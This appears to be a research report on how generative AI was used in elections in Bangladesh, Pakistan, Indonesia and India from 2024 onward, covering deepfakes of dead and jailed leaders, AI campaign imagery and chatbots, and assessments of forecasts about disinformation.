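# Generative AI in South and Southeast Asian elections since 2024: uses, effects and policy

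## The elections, the tools and what was forecast

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on large collections of existing examples. Its use in South and Southeast Asian politics spread quickly around the start of 2024. Bangladesh, Pakistan, Indonesia and India all held national elections within five months, and tools that had recently needed a specialist had become cheap or free. Parties, consultants, fans and opponents all produced synthetic media, which is any image, audio, video or text that generative AI has made or altered, whatever the purpose. Most forecasters had worried in particular that it would be used to deceive voters.

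### The votes

Bangladesh voted first, on 7 January 2024, with roughly 120 million people on the electoral roll. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina's Awami League faced little competition because the main opposition, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), boycotted the vote. The Awami League won 223 of 300 seats, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that monitors elections. ANFREL's *Bangladesh in Focus* (2024), a bulletin from a network of Asian election observers, reports that the official turnout of 41.8 per cent drew heavy criticism because some polling stations had been almost empty. The election is a poor test of whether AI can swing a vote, since the boycott had largely decided who would govern.

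Pakistan voted on 8 February. Of 128.6 million registered voters, 60.6 million turned out, according to Business Recorder's *Elections 2024* (2024). The Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI) of Imran Khan, a former prime minister then in prison, faced Nawaz Sharif's Pakistan Muslim League-Nawaz and the Pakistan People's Party. The authorities had barred the PTI from running as a party, so its candidates stood as independents. DW's *Pakistan election* (2024) reported that they won the most seats. The other two parties then formed a coalition.

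Indonesia, where 205 million people could vote, held its election six days later. Freedom House, a US non-profit, called it the largest single-day election in the world. Three men ran to succeed President Joko Widodo: Prabowo Subianto, the defence minister and a former special forces commander; Ganjar Pranowo, the ruling party's candidate; and Anies Baswedan, a former governor of Jakarta.

India voted in phases from 19 April to 1 June and announced the results on 4 June. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, put the electorate at more than 900 million. Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party sought a third term against an alliance led by the Indian National Congress.

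The most important later vote is Bangladesh's on 12 February 2026. Mass protests had driven Hasina from power in August 2024, and an interim government had banned the Awami League's activities. One large party was therefore missing again, but this time the outcome was open. The BNP under Tarique Rahman faced an eleven-party alliance that included the Islamist Jamaat-e-Islami and the National Citizen Party, which protest leaders had founded. About 59 per cent of 127.7 million registered voters took part, and the BNP won 209 seats.

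### How the tools work

Five techniques matter here, and they differ mostly in what the user has to supply.

*Voice cloning* starts from recordings of one person. A speech model already trained on many speakers converts the recordings into a set of numbers describing the voice, then uses those numbers to generate audio of any typed text. Microsoft's VALL-E, presented in January 2023, needed about three seconds of speech. Longer recordings usually give a closer likeness because the maker can continue training the model on that one voice. Politicians are easy to clone because hours of their clear public speech are available, and dead politicians are not much harder if recordings survive.

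*Lip-syncing* needs a real video of the person and a new soundtrack. A model trained on many hours of talking faces redraws the mouth in each frame to match the new audio and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. If a politician's speech is first machine-translated and voiced with a clone of his voice, lip-syncing produces a video of him giving it in a language he does not speak.

To make a *face-swap*, the user supplies a video of a performer and pictures of the face to insert, such as a politician's. In the older method, one network compresses images of both faces into a shared description of expression and angle, and a separate decoder for each person turns that description back into a face. Using the politician's decoder on the performer's frames produces the politician's face with the performer's expressions. This method needed hundreds of pictures and a long training run, but newer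 programs need only one photograph.

*Image generators* such as Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E can make a picture from a single sentence. Developers usually add random noise to captioned pictures and train the model to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's description. Users can also add a photograph, which is how they turn a candidate's face into a cartoon.

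*Text-to-video*, the last of these tools to mature, applies much the same procedure to many frames together, so that a face stays consistent from one frame to the next. OpenAI first showed its video model Sora on 15 February 2024, the day after Indonesians voted, and released it that December. Google's Veo 3 added matching speech in May 2025. Campaigns in 2024 therefore had good cloned voices and good still images but little realistic video generated from text. Campaigns in Bangladesh in 2026 had all three, so findings from the first round of elections may not apply to the second.

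A cheapfake is misleading content made without AI, by cutting, mislabelling or ordinary editing. Examples include an old photograph of a riot with a new caption, or footage slowed until the speaker seems drunk. Cheapfakes can be convincing, and they can do as much harm as content made with AI.

A deepfake is a synthetic image, audio or video of a real person. People use the word loosely, which makes deepfakes hard to count. Context defined them as AI-made video or audio "broadcast as authentic", but the same article applied the word to campaign messages that their maker planned to watermark. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) points out that some researchers use the word only for images made without the subject's consent, while others use it for everything generative AI produces. A count in the widest sense includes both a candidate's holiday greeting and a fabricated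 confession. It is therefore best not to infer intent from the word alone, and a *deceptive* deepfake is one that somebody presents as a genuine recording.

### Four kinds of portrayal

Daepp and colleagues interviewed people making and checking AI portrayals of politicians in India and Taiwan. They sort these portrayals by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden, and by whether the portrayal promotes or disparages the politician. A label or watermark can make the use of AI obvious, but more often a cartoonish or too-perfect look does.

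| | Obvious | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Promotional** | Soft fake: a candidate's cloned voice singing a song | Authorised fake: a speech dubbed into another language with the candidate's approval |
| **Derogatory** | "Deep roast": two opposition leaders' faces swapped into a Bollywood scene about their failures | Deceptive deepfake: a speech altered to add controversial statements |

The scheme is useful because most of the public argument concerned only the bottom right cell. It is weaker at the top right, where hidden promotion is assumed to have the politician's consent. Before the Indonesian vote, AI-made clips on TikTok showed Prabowo and Anies speaking fluent Arabic, and Context reported that the clips carried no label. Fluent Arabic is a flattering skill in a mostly Muslim country, and a viewer could easily believe the candidates had it. Such a clip promotes the candidate and deceives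 the voter, whether or not a campaign approved it.

The four cells also cover only portrayals of people, so they leave out uses of AI that don't require faking anybody. Daepp and colleagues found people using AI to reword the same post many times, so that a coordinated campaign looked spontaneous, and to tailor videos to an audience's caste or occupation.

### What the forecasters expected

By mid-2023, AI was already widely expected to increase misinformation. Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023) described a "near-certain rise in misinformation" and cited estimates that AI might soon produce 99 per cent or more of all information on the internet. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a later survey of AI researchers, 86 per cent of whom were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

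The most quoted forecast came from the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), published a few days after Bangladesh voted. The 1,490 experts the Forum surveyed ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Forum wrote that this risk "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies" in that time, and its companion article, *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), listed Bangladesh, India, Indonesia and Pakistan among the countries about to vote.

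The Forum reasoned that easy-to-use interfaces had removed the need for special skill, and that neither people nor detection software could reliably tell AI output from human work. It said several campaigns at once would probably overwhelm the social media companies. False content would become more personal and spread through closed messaging services such as WhatsApp, and it would keep its emotional force even with a warning label. New governments might then lose legitimacy, which could lead to unrest or violence. The Forum also noted that raising the suspicion that something is fabricated could be enough, even without a fake. Politicians can exploit this suspicion by dismissing genuine recordings as fake, and the advantage they gain is called the liar's dividend.

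The ranking is weaker evidence for a coming surge in deepfakes than its fame suggests. Respondents rated how severe each risk would be, not how probable. The item covered false information of every kind, and its definition included a significant shift of public opinion towards distrust, so respondents were rating the severity of false information that had succeeded in changing opinion. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies", a separate item, came 29th. Only about 12 per cent of the respondents lived in Southern or South-eastern Asia.

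In 2023, more than 11,000 people answered a second World Economic Forum survey about threats to their own countries. False information ranked first in India, fifth in Pakistan and 18th in Indonesia. In Bangladesh, energy shortages ranked first and false information was not in the top five.

Specialists in the region gave more concrete reasons for worry. Nuurrianti Jalli, who studies misinformation at Oklahoma State University, told Context that deepfakes of all three Indonesian candidates could influence the outcome because AI allowed targeting faster and on a larger scale than people could manage. Sayeed Al-Zaman of Jahangirnagar University said that even poor-quality deepfakes were misleading people in Bangladesh. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the advocacy group Access Now thought platforms were less prepared than in the previous round of elections, partly because new laws on online content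 had made them reluctant to act. In Pakistan, the lawyer and activist Dad (2024) wrote in *The deepfake elections are here* that synthetic media could shape how voters think and eventually affect results, and that nobody yet knew how election observers would measure this.

Three features of the region recur in these warnings. The first is WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption, which prevents both the company and fact-checkers from watching a false clip spread. Such clips also usually arrive from a relative or neighbour. The second is the number of languages. Dubbing lets one small team address voters across India, though AI tools still work less well in many of the smaller languages. The third is uneven literacy, both ordinary and digital. Sound and video reach people who do not read, and Dad described places where TikTok, Facebook and YouTube are the whole internet for their users. Internet access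 also varies. The World Economic Forum put penetration at 88 per cent in Indonesia and nearly 50 per cent in India, where a fake on social media could reach roughly half the population only second-hand.

None of the forecasters said what evidence would prove them wrong, so this report infers a test from their wording. If the predicted flood occurred, deceptive deepfakes should make up a large share of election content, or at least of false election content, and many voters should have seen them and believed they were real. The stronger claim, of radical disruption, would require that synthetic media changed votes or caused people to reject a result in more than one country by January 2026.

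The words "because of" are essential to the forecast. Pakistan's opposition rejected the results in 2024, but International IDEA records that critics often cited the shutdown of mobile phone service on polling day. Bangladesh's government fell within the two years, after protests that began over quotas for government jobs. If the words "because of" were ignored, both events would confirm the forecast, even with AI playing no part in either.

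### The sceptics' reply

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) disputed these fears in *Misinformation reloaded?* before any of the four countries had voted. They argued that producing more false content would not make people consume more of it, because consumption is limited by demand. The internet already holds far more false content than anyone reads, and a small group of committed partisans consumes most of what is read. They also expected better-looking content to make little difference, since Photoshop had existed for decades and fact-checkers were still struggling mainly with mislabelled pictures and crude edits. On personal targeting, they argued that the main expense was reaching people rather than writing the messages, and that studies of targeted political advertising had found small effects at best.

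They also estimated that misleading content is so rare compared with reliable news that AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to tip the balance in favor of misleading content.

This argument is strong for the places it came from. But the ratio depends on how much false content people see to begin with, and the three authors acknowledge that most of their evidence concerns wealthy democracies and that they cannot rule out a larger harm elsewhere. A family WhatsApp group in Uttar Pradesh may have a different mix from an American news feed, but nobody had measured this well enough to say. The point about reaching people also seems weaker in India. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs a company that makes political deepfakes, told Context that he would send personalised videos to hundreds of thousands of party workers, who would forward them to friends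 and family. A party with that many volunteers already has a distribution network, which an anonymous forger lacks, so if the sceptics' argument fails in India, it probably fails first for the parties' own material and only later for deception by outsiders.

Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* argued that many of the fears were overblown but that AI might still change the media landscape in harmful ways. Looking back in July 2025, Simon and Altay concluded that the predicted effects had not arrived and that politicians' own willingness to lie had mattered far more. They limited this conclusion to broadly democratic systems, so it doesn't fit Bangladesh in January 2024 well. In *Generative AI and elections*, a shorter version, they say cheapfakes persist because they are "good enough", since audiences care about the story a clip supports, not how polished it is. They also acknowledge that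 AI content could have a stronger effect where little other information circulates.

Nanjappa (2026), in *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur*, reported a further warning on 21 October 2026 from Indian intelligence officials, who expected a surge in deepfakes before seven states vote in 2027. One official said hostile groups normally put out five to ten fake videos of political leaders a day, but would aim for at least 100 to 150 a day near the elections, to exhaust fact-checkers so that some fakes went unchallenged. Officials expected rural areas to be worst affected, through WhatsApp forwards and mass calls with cloned voices.

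Unlike the 2024 forecasts, this one includes a figure that somebody could check, but the officials who gave it are unnamed and offered no basis for it. The claim is also narrower than it sounds, because 150 videos a day could well overwhelm a few fact-checking desks and still be a tiny fraction of what Indian voters watch.

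## Case reports: speeches by dead and jailed leaders

Political parties released some of the best-known deepfakes of 2024 under their own names, showing leaders who could not campaign because they were dead, in prison or too ill. The parties mostly admitted that AI had made the speeches, so the public argument was less about forgery than about whether anyone may create new speeches for a leader who cannot object.

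### Suharto in Indonesia

On 7 January 2024, a video of Suharto appeared on the social media accounts of Erwin Aksa, a parliamentary candidate and deputy chairman of Golkar, the party most closely associated with Suharto's rule. Suharto, an army general, ruled Indonesia for 32 years, resigned in 1998 amid economic crisis and mass unrest, and died in 2008. Historians estimate that between 200,000 and 800,000 people died in the anti-communist purge that accompanied his rise in 1965 and 1966, according to BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign*.

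The video lasts just under three minutes. Subadi (2024) transcribed the speech in *Etika Penggunaan Artificial Intelligence dalam Iklan Politik*, an Indonesian study of the ethics of AI in political advertising. The figure wears a batik shirt and a traditional cap, introduces himself as Indonesia's second president, and invites viewers to elect Golkar representatives who can continue his dream of progress. He takes credit for toll roads, dams and thousands of primary schools, and says that two later presidents, Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono and Joko Widodo, carried on the work. He does not mention the killings, the corruption or the riots of 1998. He also wants modern schools for AI and cybersecurity, and wants the state food agency to fight people who hoard rice.

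Aksa was asking for seats in parliament. Golkar had no presidential candidate of its own and supported Prabowo, Suharto's former son-in-law. The speech never mentions Prabowo, but Futurism (2024) and some commenters read it as an endorsement of him.

Baharudin (2024), in *Spread of deepfakes in Indonesia highlights need for effective regulation*, reported that the video had 4.2 million views on X within five days. By February it had more than 4.7 million, according to Chen's *AI ‘resurrects’ long dead dictator in murky new era of deepfake electioneering*. Neither figure measures how many people watched to the end.

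Aksa disclosed in his post on X that the video was made with AI, as the translation in DailyAI's *Indonesian dictator resurrected by AI for election propaganda* (2024) shows. The speech itself promotes AI schools but doesn't include this disclosure. Anyone who heard it without seeing the post would have had to rely mainly on knowing that Suharto was dead to recognize that it was fake.

The reaction was hostile on X and more mixed elsewhere. On 12 January, Subadi collected 305 comments from Aksa's accounts on four platforms and classed 134 as negative, 131 as neutral and 40 as positive. Of the 100 comments from X, 65 were negative and one was positive. On Facebook, 27 were negative and 17 were positive. Most of the negative comments objected to using a dead man at all, and one said that people who have died are best not dug up. But the categories are loose. Many "neutral" comments supported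 a presidential candidate, and Subadi gives the same comment, which thanks Suharto and predicts that Prabowo will carry on his ideals, as an example of both neutral and positive. The count is decent evidence that the video annoyed people on X, but poor evidence of what Indonesian voters thought.

Some critics who had lived under the dictatorship had political concerns. Anton Pratama, a 55-year-old retired officer whose son showed him the video, told Chen he was afraid that Suharto and his ideology were becoming popular again, not that people would believe Suharto was alive.

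### Tamil Nadu's former chief ministers

In the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu, film stars and screenwriters founded or led the main parties for decades, and their successors have struggled to match their appeal. M. Karunanidhi, a screenwriter who served five terms as chief minister for the Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK), died in 2018. His son M. K. Stalin was chief minister in 2024. Karunanidhi's rival J. Jayalalithaa, a former actress who led the All India Anna Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (AIADMK), died in 2016.

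A synthetic Karunanidhi first appeared in September 2023. It addressed a DMK youth conference that drew 500,000 people on 21 January 2024, and two days later it congratulated T. R. Baalu, an 82-year-old party colleague, at the launch of his autobiography. Senthil Nayagam, whose company Muonium made the book-launch video, explained the process in Al Jazeera's *How AI is resurrecting dead Indian politicians as election looms* (2024).

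Nayagam trained a speech model on public recordings of Karunanidhi. The video showed the leader as he looked in the 1990s, with the dark glasses and yellow shawl that Tamil voters remembered, rather than as the frail man of his last years. Local DMK workers supplied the script, party officials vetted it, and Baalu's team approved the project. The organisers projected the eight-minute recording on a large screen. The voice was close to the original, but the lips did not quite match the audio, which Nayagam blamed on a shortage of good video. The party's own digital wing made the video of the conference speech, in which the mouth movements were better but still inconsistent. Both videos carried clear AI labels.

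Most of the book-launch speech praised Stalin. The synthetic Karunanidhi listed his son's cash payments, student debt relief and policies for women, then commended him for saving lives during the Covid-19 pandemic, which began more than a year after Karunanidhi died. At the conference, the synthetic Karunanidhi complained that the states had lost rights during ten years under Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP).

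DMK spokesman Dharanidharan Selvam told Al Jazeera that the conference video was meant to enthuse party workers. In The Nation's *Deepfake videos and images grow ahead of Indian polls, stirring unease*, he spoke of novelty and of entertainment to draw crowds. Nayagam was franker about the appeal, telling Al Jazeera that attributing a statement to a particular person "gives more value to it". He also made a commercial argument in The Star's *Ghost in the machine* (2024), saying that crowds are hard to bring in and that a party can stage only so many laser and drone shows.

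The AIADMK answered on 24 February, Jayalalithaa's birthday, by playing an audio clip of her cloned voice at its headquarters. She opens by thanking "this technology" for the chance to speak (India TV, 2024), then recalls her government's welfare schemes and asks people to support Edappadi K. Palaniswami, the party's general secretary. Palaniswami had risen after her death by allying himself with her aide V. K. Sasikala, but the two later fell out. Many people still regard Sasikala as the true heir, according to South First's *Election, AI strategists and borrowed charisma* (2025). Because Palaniswami's side controlled the party, it could choose which of the two rivals the cloned voice endorsed.

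H. Vasanthakumar, a more local figure, represented Kanniyakumari, at the southern tip of India, in parliament for the Congress party until he died of Covid-19 in August 2020. His son Vijay Vasanth won the seat in 2021 and was defending it in 2024. According to Index on Censorship (2024), a video of the father appeared on Instagram four days before voting began. It runs for a little over a minute. In it he says that he has "departed physically", regrets the work he left unfinished, and calls Vijay his heir, according to The News Minute's *Kanniyakumari Congress candidate has his deceased father’s deepfake campaigning for him*. Vijay used the video in his campaign.

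Another candidate used a real recording instead of AI. DT Next's *Candidates use yesteryear leaders in AI, audio, lookalike model* (2024) described voters in South Chennai answering calls from unknown numbers and hearing an old speech in which Jayalalithaa asked for votes for J. Jayavardhan, the AIADMK candidate there.

The makers of these videos expected much more work ahead of the 2026 state election. In June 2025 a founder of an AI company told South First that the industry was "weaponising nostalgia". By then the DMK had also used a synthetic Karunanidhi at its 75th anniversary to assure voters that Stalin was his true successor. The political scientist Sandeep Shastri doubted that such videos would have much effect on voters under 30, and thought they strengthened existing loyalties without changing anyone's preference.

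A new party led by the film star Vijay finished ahead of both the DMK and AIADMK alliances, and Stalin lost. A single election with many other issues cannot show that the videos were useless. If Shastri is right, they would affect the turnout and morale of loyal supporters, which the result does not isolate. The result is still some evidence against the idea that a dead leader's charisma passes reliably to whoever controls the voice clone.

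### Imran Khan and Buddhadeb Bhattacharjee

Imran Khan's AI speech looked similar to those of dead leaders, but he was alive and could send instructions from jail, where he had been since August 2023. The authorities barred his party, the PTI, from holding public rallies, and state censors had banned him from radio and television, according to DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* (2023). The PTI therefore held an online rally on the night of 17 December 2023. After five hours of live speeches, it played a four-minute address in Khan's cloned voice.

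Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* (2023) gives the PTI's account of how it made the address. Khan sent a shorthand script through his lawyers, and party workers expanded it into his usual style of speaking. They turned the text into audio with software from ElevenLabs, a US company, and played it over old footage and photographs, with genuine clips of Khan at the start and end. Samaa TV (2023) reproduced a post in which the PTI's social media chief thanked one colleague for staying up 36 hours, another for translation and a third for getting the notes from Khan.

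A caption shown at intervals described the audio as the "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes". This label is better than most because it told viewers where both the text and the voice came from. It still leaves some doubt about whether Khan approved the wording, since supplying notes is a weaker form of approval than reading the final text. The speech opens with Khan praising the social media team for its "historic attempt", a line the team could easily have written for him.

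The rally drew more than 4.5 million views across three platforms, although the monitoring group NetBlocks recorded seven hours of social media restrictions that night. One listener, a business manager in Lahore, found the voice unconvincing and the grammar strange. Another, a media worker, was pleased to see a party trying new tools.

The PTI used the clone of Khan again after the vote on 8 February, releasing a victory speech "from behind bars" (Fortune, 2024) before the authorities had announced the final result. In December the party had mostly used the clone to ask supporters to turn out. The wording mattered more this time because the party was claiming victory in a disputed count, in which its candidates had come first without a majority.

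The best defence of the PTI's use of a voice clone is that the state had silenced its leader. Khan could send notes out of prison through his lawyers, and the clone let the party present them in his voice. Having someone else read the notes aloud would have been more transparent, but less like a rally. Khan could also have disowned the speech through the same lawyers, which mattered because false clips of Pakistani politicians were also circulating.

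During the 2024 campaign in West Bengal, the Communist Party of India (Marxist), or CPI(M), released a two-minute AI video of Buddhadeb Bhattacharjee, a former chief minister from the party, attacking both Modi and Mamata Banerjee, the state's chief minister. Bhattacharjee was 80, ill and confined to his flat. The CPI(M) said he had consented, ThePrint reported. *CPI(M) 2024 video*, an entry in the records of the digital-rights group SFLC.in, adds that he agreed to the use of his face and voice because of his ill health.

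Bhattacharjee had also campaigned from his sickbed for the 2021 state election, recording a genuine appeal in what *Time to create new history for Bengal, urges Buddhadev* (Ganguly, 2021) called "a trembling, halting voice". ThePrint called the 2024 address impassioned. Even if he approved every word, the video would have given him a vigour he no longer had, and he died in August 2024. The consent that protects a person from misuse doesn't by itself protect the audience from a false impression, and an "AI" label only partly corrects this one. The practical stakes were probably small. The analyst Subhamoy Maitra told The Week (2024) that the video would appeal slightly to educated urban supporters of the party and not at all to the poor.

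### Who may speak for the dead

Karunanidhi and Suharto could give no such consent, so their speeches cannot count as authorised fakes, however many party officials signed them off.

An AI strategist in Bengaluru, given the pseudonym Shantanu by South First, defended these videos, saying that nobody was trying to convince the public that a leader had come back to life. Politicians have long told crowds what a dead leader "would have wanted", and in his view a video of the leader saying it is the same claim in a livelier form. Parties also put dead leaders on posters without asking anyone's permission. If listeners know that the leader is not really speaking, as they do when an actor plays a historical figure, it is hard to say whom the party has wronged.

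Amber Sinha of the Mozilla Foundation agreed, speaking to Al Jazeera, that a poster and a deepfake both exploit a dead person's popularity, but said the deepfake goes several steps further because it ascribes opinions to the person. I think the difference is who is accountable for the claim.

If Palaniswami says that Jayalalithaa would have wanted him to lead, a listener can ask how he knows. Presenting the claim in her voice hides his role, although his side wrote the words. This also explains Nayagam's remark about added value, since the claim is worth more when it seems to come from someone other than the person it helps.

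Families and parties are the obvious ones to give permission on a dead leader's behalf. Devika Malik, a technology policy consultant, told Al Jazeera that Indian law protects the dead against defamation but gives them no established rights over the use of their likeness, so consent is mainly an ethical matter. There is a good case for letting heirs decide, because they knew the person, they suffer if someone abuses the likeness, and without a gatekeeper anyone can use it. In 2025 the Indonesian news agency ANTARA checked another synthetic Suharto, shown commenting on allegations that Joko Widodo's university diploma was fake.

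The heirs in these cases benefited from the speeches, so they were not neutral. Stalin's party used an AI-generated Karunanidhi to praise Stalin, and an AI-generated version of Vijay Vasanth's father endorsed him. A party is not neutral either, particularly when two factions claim the same founder. Even a neutral heir could approve only the use of the face and voice, since nobody can know what Karunanidhi would have thought of his son's handling of a pandemic that began after his death. Old recordings avoid this problem, and written instructions that a leader left while alive might too, if they covered the subject of the speech.

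The remaining claim, that a well-known death makes the clip harmless, is strong as far as simple deception goes. A caption can disappear when people forward a video, but viewers still know that Suharto is dead, and The Conversation (2024) counted his video among the deepfakes that are fairly easy to debunk. Vasanthakumar even mentions his own death in his clip. The protection is not perfect, though. The Quint still published a fact-check, *This Video of H Vasanthakumar Campaiging For His Son is a Deepfake*, and the deepfake maker Jadoun told The Star that many Indians take AI products to be true.

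But Anton Pratama's objection applies even if every viewer knows the video is synthetic. Priyono (2024), in *Countenancing Disinformation*, makes the same objection at length, arguing that such a video can alter the collective memory of a period. Priyono points to comments in which people prayed for Suharto and called him the best leader. Indonesians aged 40 or younger made up most of the electorate, and the oldest of them were about 14 when he fell from power. Many of them have few memories of his rule to compare with the video's portrayal of a kindly old man worrying about the price of rice.

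This is plausible, but neither Priyono nor Subadi measured whether anyone thought better of Suharto after watching. His official reputation did improve when the president's office named him a National Hero on 10 November 2025, a decision a Golkar official defended in VOI's *Hero Title Debate* (2025). Prabowo, who was president by then, had served under Suharto and married his daughter, and those ties explain the award much better than a three-minute video does.

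## Case reports: a cartoon candidate and invented voters

Prabowo Subianto campaigned in 2024 with an AI-generated cartoon portrait. Sixteen months later, party supporters in Bangladesh began posting realistic videos of voters who did not exist. Neither case involved forged statements by real politicians, which forecasters had mostly worried about.

### Prabowo's cartoon

Prabowo was 72 and had campaigned as a fiery nationalist in the 2014 and 2019 presidential elections, losing both. The army had dismissed him in the late 1990s amid allegations of human rights abuses, which he has always denied. *AI and Political Campaigns in the Indonesian Presidential Election 2024* (Prawira, Asy’ari and Alawi, 2026) links his earlier defeats partly to these allegations, especially the allegation that he was involved in the disappearance of pro-democracy activists.

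For Prabowo's third attempt at the presidency, his team presented him as *gemoy*, Indonesian slang for cute and cuddly. The Reuters report *Generative AI faces major test as Indonesia holds largest election* (Lamb, Potkin and Teresia, 2024) describes the cartoon central to this new image. The cartoon has big eyes and chubby cheeks, makes Korean-style finger hearts and cradles Prabowo's cat, Bobby. It appeared on billboards, sweatshirts and stickers across the country.

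Artists made the pictures with the image generator Midjourney, whose guidelines barred political campaigning. Lusi Yulistia and her husband took a commission to draw Prabowo and his running mate, Gibran Rakabuming Raka, President Joko Widodo's son. In the full Reuters report, which Rappler published, she said she used Midjourney only to turn an original photograph "into a certain theme".

Posts tagged #Prabowo had about 19 billion views on TikTok by early February 2024. That figure covers everything tagged with his name, so it doesn't measure the cartoon's audience. Much of the gemoy material didn't need AI. Prabowo had a trademark dance, which he performed even in televised debates when the discussion became heated.

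Supporters could also make their own images on a website called Fotober2.AI, which pictured them with Prabowo and Gibran at a graduation, on a mountain or over coffee. Users sent these selfies to their friends, which made it cheaper for the campaign to reach voters. Prawira and colleagues cite 55 million viewers within 40 days of the site's launch, but they don't report how many people made a picture. Another site, PrabowoGibran.ai, supplied AI art to the campaign's 15,000 "cyber troop" volunteers and tracked what people were posting about the candidate.

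In *The great rebrand*, Tapsell, an Indonesia specialist at the Australian National University, criticises the whole approach as "toxic positivity". He accepts that the pictures were often obviously artificial and that the campaign didn't mean them as outright lies, but he objects that they made Prabowo likeable while he avoided scrutiny. Prabowo gave one interview to a foreign outlet during the campaign and was the only candidate who did not answer a Human Rights Watch questionnaire. Fact-checkers had prepared for deepfakes, but the cartoon pictures of Prabowo contained no factual claims for them to check.

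This is a fair criticism of the campaign, but only a small part of it concerns AI. Without AI, an illustrator could still have drawn the same grandfather and Prabowo could still have refused interviews. The image probably worked best on people who didn't remember his old one, and millions of young voters were not yet born when the army dismissed him. A 19-year-old shopkeeper told Reuters that gemoy was the main reason she would vote for him. She is only one voter, and Tapsell thinks Joko Widodo's support mattered more than anything else.

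Many of the complaints on X during the campaign came from artists, who used the hashtag #TolakGambarAI ("reject AI images") to object that image generators exploited their work without permission and that a well-funded campaign was using the output instead of hiring them. They were not worried about deception. Other users defended the pictures as innovation. Prawira and colleagues found sentiment hostile to Prabowo's images, but they prioritized posts with more than 500 interactions, which probably overrepresents strong opinions.

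### The advertisement with AI-generated children

In November 2023 the campaign ran a television commercial for Prabowo's promise of free milk for primary school pupils. A group of activists complained to Bawaslu, the election supervisory agency, that the commercial featured child actors. Budisatrio Djiwandono, a campaign spokesman and Prabowo's nephew, replied that the campaign had hired no children and had used AI to generate the images from text. He said the commercial therefore complied with the ban on using children in campaigns, according to Asia News Network's *Prabowo-Gibran team says AI characters used in campaign ad* (2023). He also said he could understand why some had mistaken the characters for real people.

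Indonesia's 2017 election law bars campaigners from involving citizens who do not have the right to vote, and the voting age is 17. DKPP's *Salinan Putusan Perkara 56 Tahun 2024 Bawaslu Purworejo* (2024), a ruling from the ethics council for election officials, describes a man in Central Java whom a court convicted under this provision in a case about his 16-year-old child. He received a probationary sentence and denied involving anyone without that right. Budisatrio also cited a separate child protection law, which bars the misuse of children for political activities, according to Gutzy Asia's *Indonesian election supervisory board to take action against early campaign ads* (2023).

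The commercial complied with these rules if their only purpose is to protect children from exploitation, because no child worked on a set or became the face of a party. If they are also meant to keep the emotional appeal of children out of politics, the campaign got around them, since viewers still saw smiling pupils. The wording favours the campaign, because a synthetic child is not a citizen who can be involved.

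An event where Gibran gave out milk, allegedly with real children taking part, caused more trouble. VOI's *Bawaslu Jakut Calls KPAI Regarding Gibran's Campaign To Distribute Milk* reports that the North Jakarta branch of Bawaslu turned to the national child protection commission over the event.

### Chatbots and illustrators

Ganjar Pranowo's team launched the chatbot Ganjar Twin AI and three other apps on 5 January 2024. The chatbot used his speeches, media statements and biographies to imitate how he spoke, and it explained his 21 programmes to voters. The team said the apps would make the ticket more accessible and prevent disinformation, according to Koran Madura's *Top abis ini 4 aplikasi yang diluncurkan TPN Ganjar Mahfud* (2024). Campaign staff also had a dashboard, built with OpenAI's technology, that collected online data, predicted talking points and sent alerts about the candidate.

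Ganjar's team had also used AI images to make him look younger and more fashionable, but he moved away from them as the artists' protest grew. In January his team bought an X user's drawing of him and his running mate with a penguin and put it on a billboard in Yogyakarta. Ganjar wrote that AI images were good but that handmade work felt more alive.

Anies Baswedan's campaign took a political stand against AI images, which threatened illustrators' income. It used human illustrators, and at a meeting with artists in Bandung it presented this as respect for their creativity and rights. But in January 2024 it launched a WhatsApp chatbot, powered by OpenAI's technology, that answered questions about his policies. Prawira and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that Anies did not use generative AI at all. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Digital Imaginary Contens in the 2024 Presidential Election*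 (Waty, Ihsan and colleagues, 2025) describes both the chatbot and the absence of AI pictures.

Prabowo's camp had launched a similar chatbot in December but soon withdrew it because it said Indonesia's state ideology had seven pillars instead of five. A campaign can check a cartoon poster before printing it, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each voter in a private conversation, where the candidate's staff and critics are less likely to notice a mistake. Every Indonesian schoolchild learns the five pillars, so a less obvious error, such as a wrong figure for fuel subsidies, could have lasted much longer.

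Some candidates used AI where voters could not see it. The consultant Yose Rizal told Reuters that he had sold his app, Pemilu.AI, to 700 legislative candidates, a number Reuters could not confirm. The app wrote speeches, slogans and posts for a particular constituency using OpenAI's models, despite the company's ban on campaign use. Candidates chose how they wanted to come across, and Rizal said the most popular choices were "humble" and "religious".

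### Bangladesh's synthetic street interviews

In mid-June 2025, a few weeks after Google released its video generator Veo 3, campaign videos imitating street interviews began to appear on Facebook in Bangladesh. Party supporters used Veo 3 to generate a reporter asking passers-by how they would vote. Most clips lasted eight seconds, and some makers joined several into a longer video.

Two AI-generated videos show invented voters supporting Jamaat-e-Islami. In one, a woman returning from the market says she will vote for the party, and the vermilion in the parting of her hair marks her as Hindu. In the other, a tired rickshaw puller chooses the scales, Jamaat's electoral symbol, because he wants justice.

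Toma (2025), in *GenAI Storms Bangladesh’s Pre-Election Campaigns*, studied these videos for Dismislab, a Bangladeshi fact-checking and media research organisation. The sample was every distinct AI-made campaign video that appeared on Toma's own Facebook feed between 18 and 28 June. Together, the 70 videos had more than 23 million views and a million reactions, an average of about 328,000 views per video.

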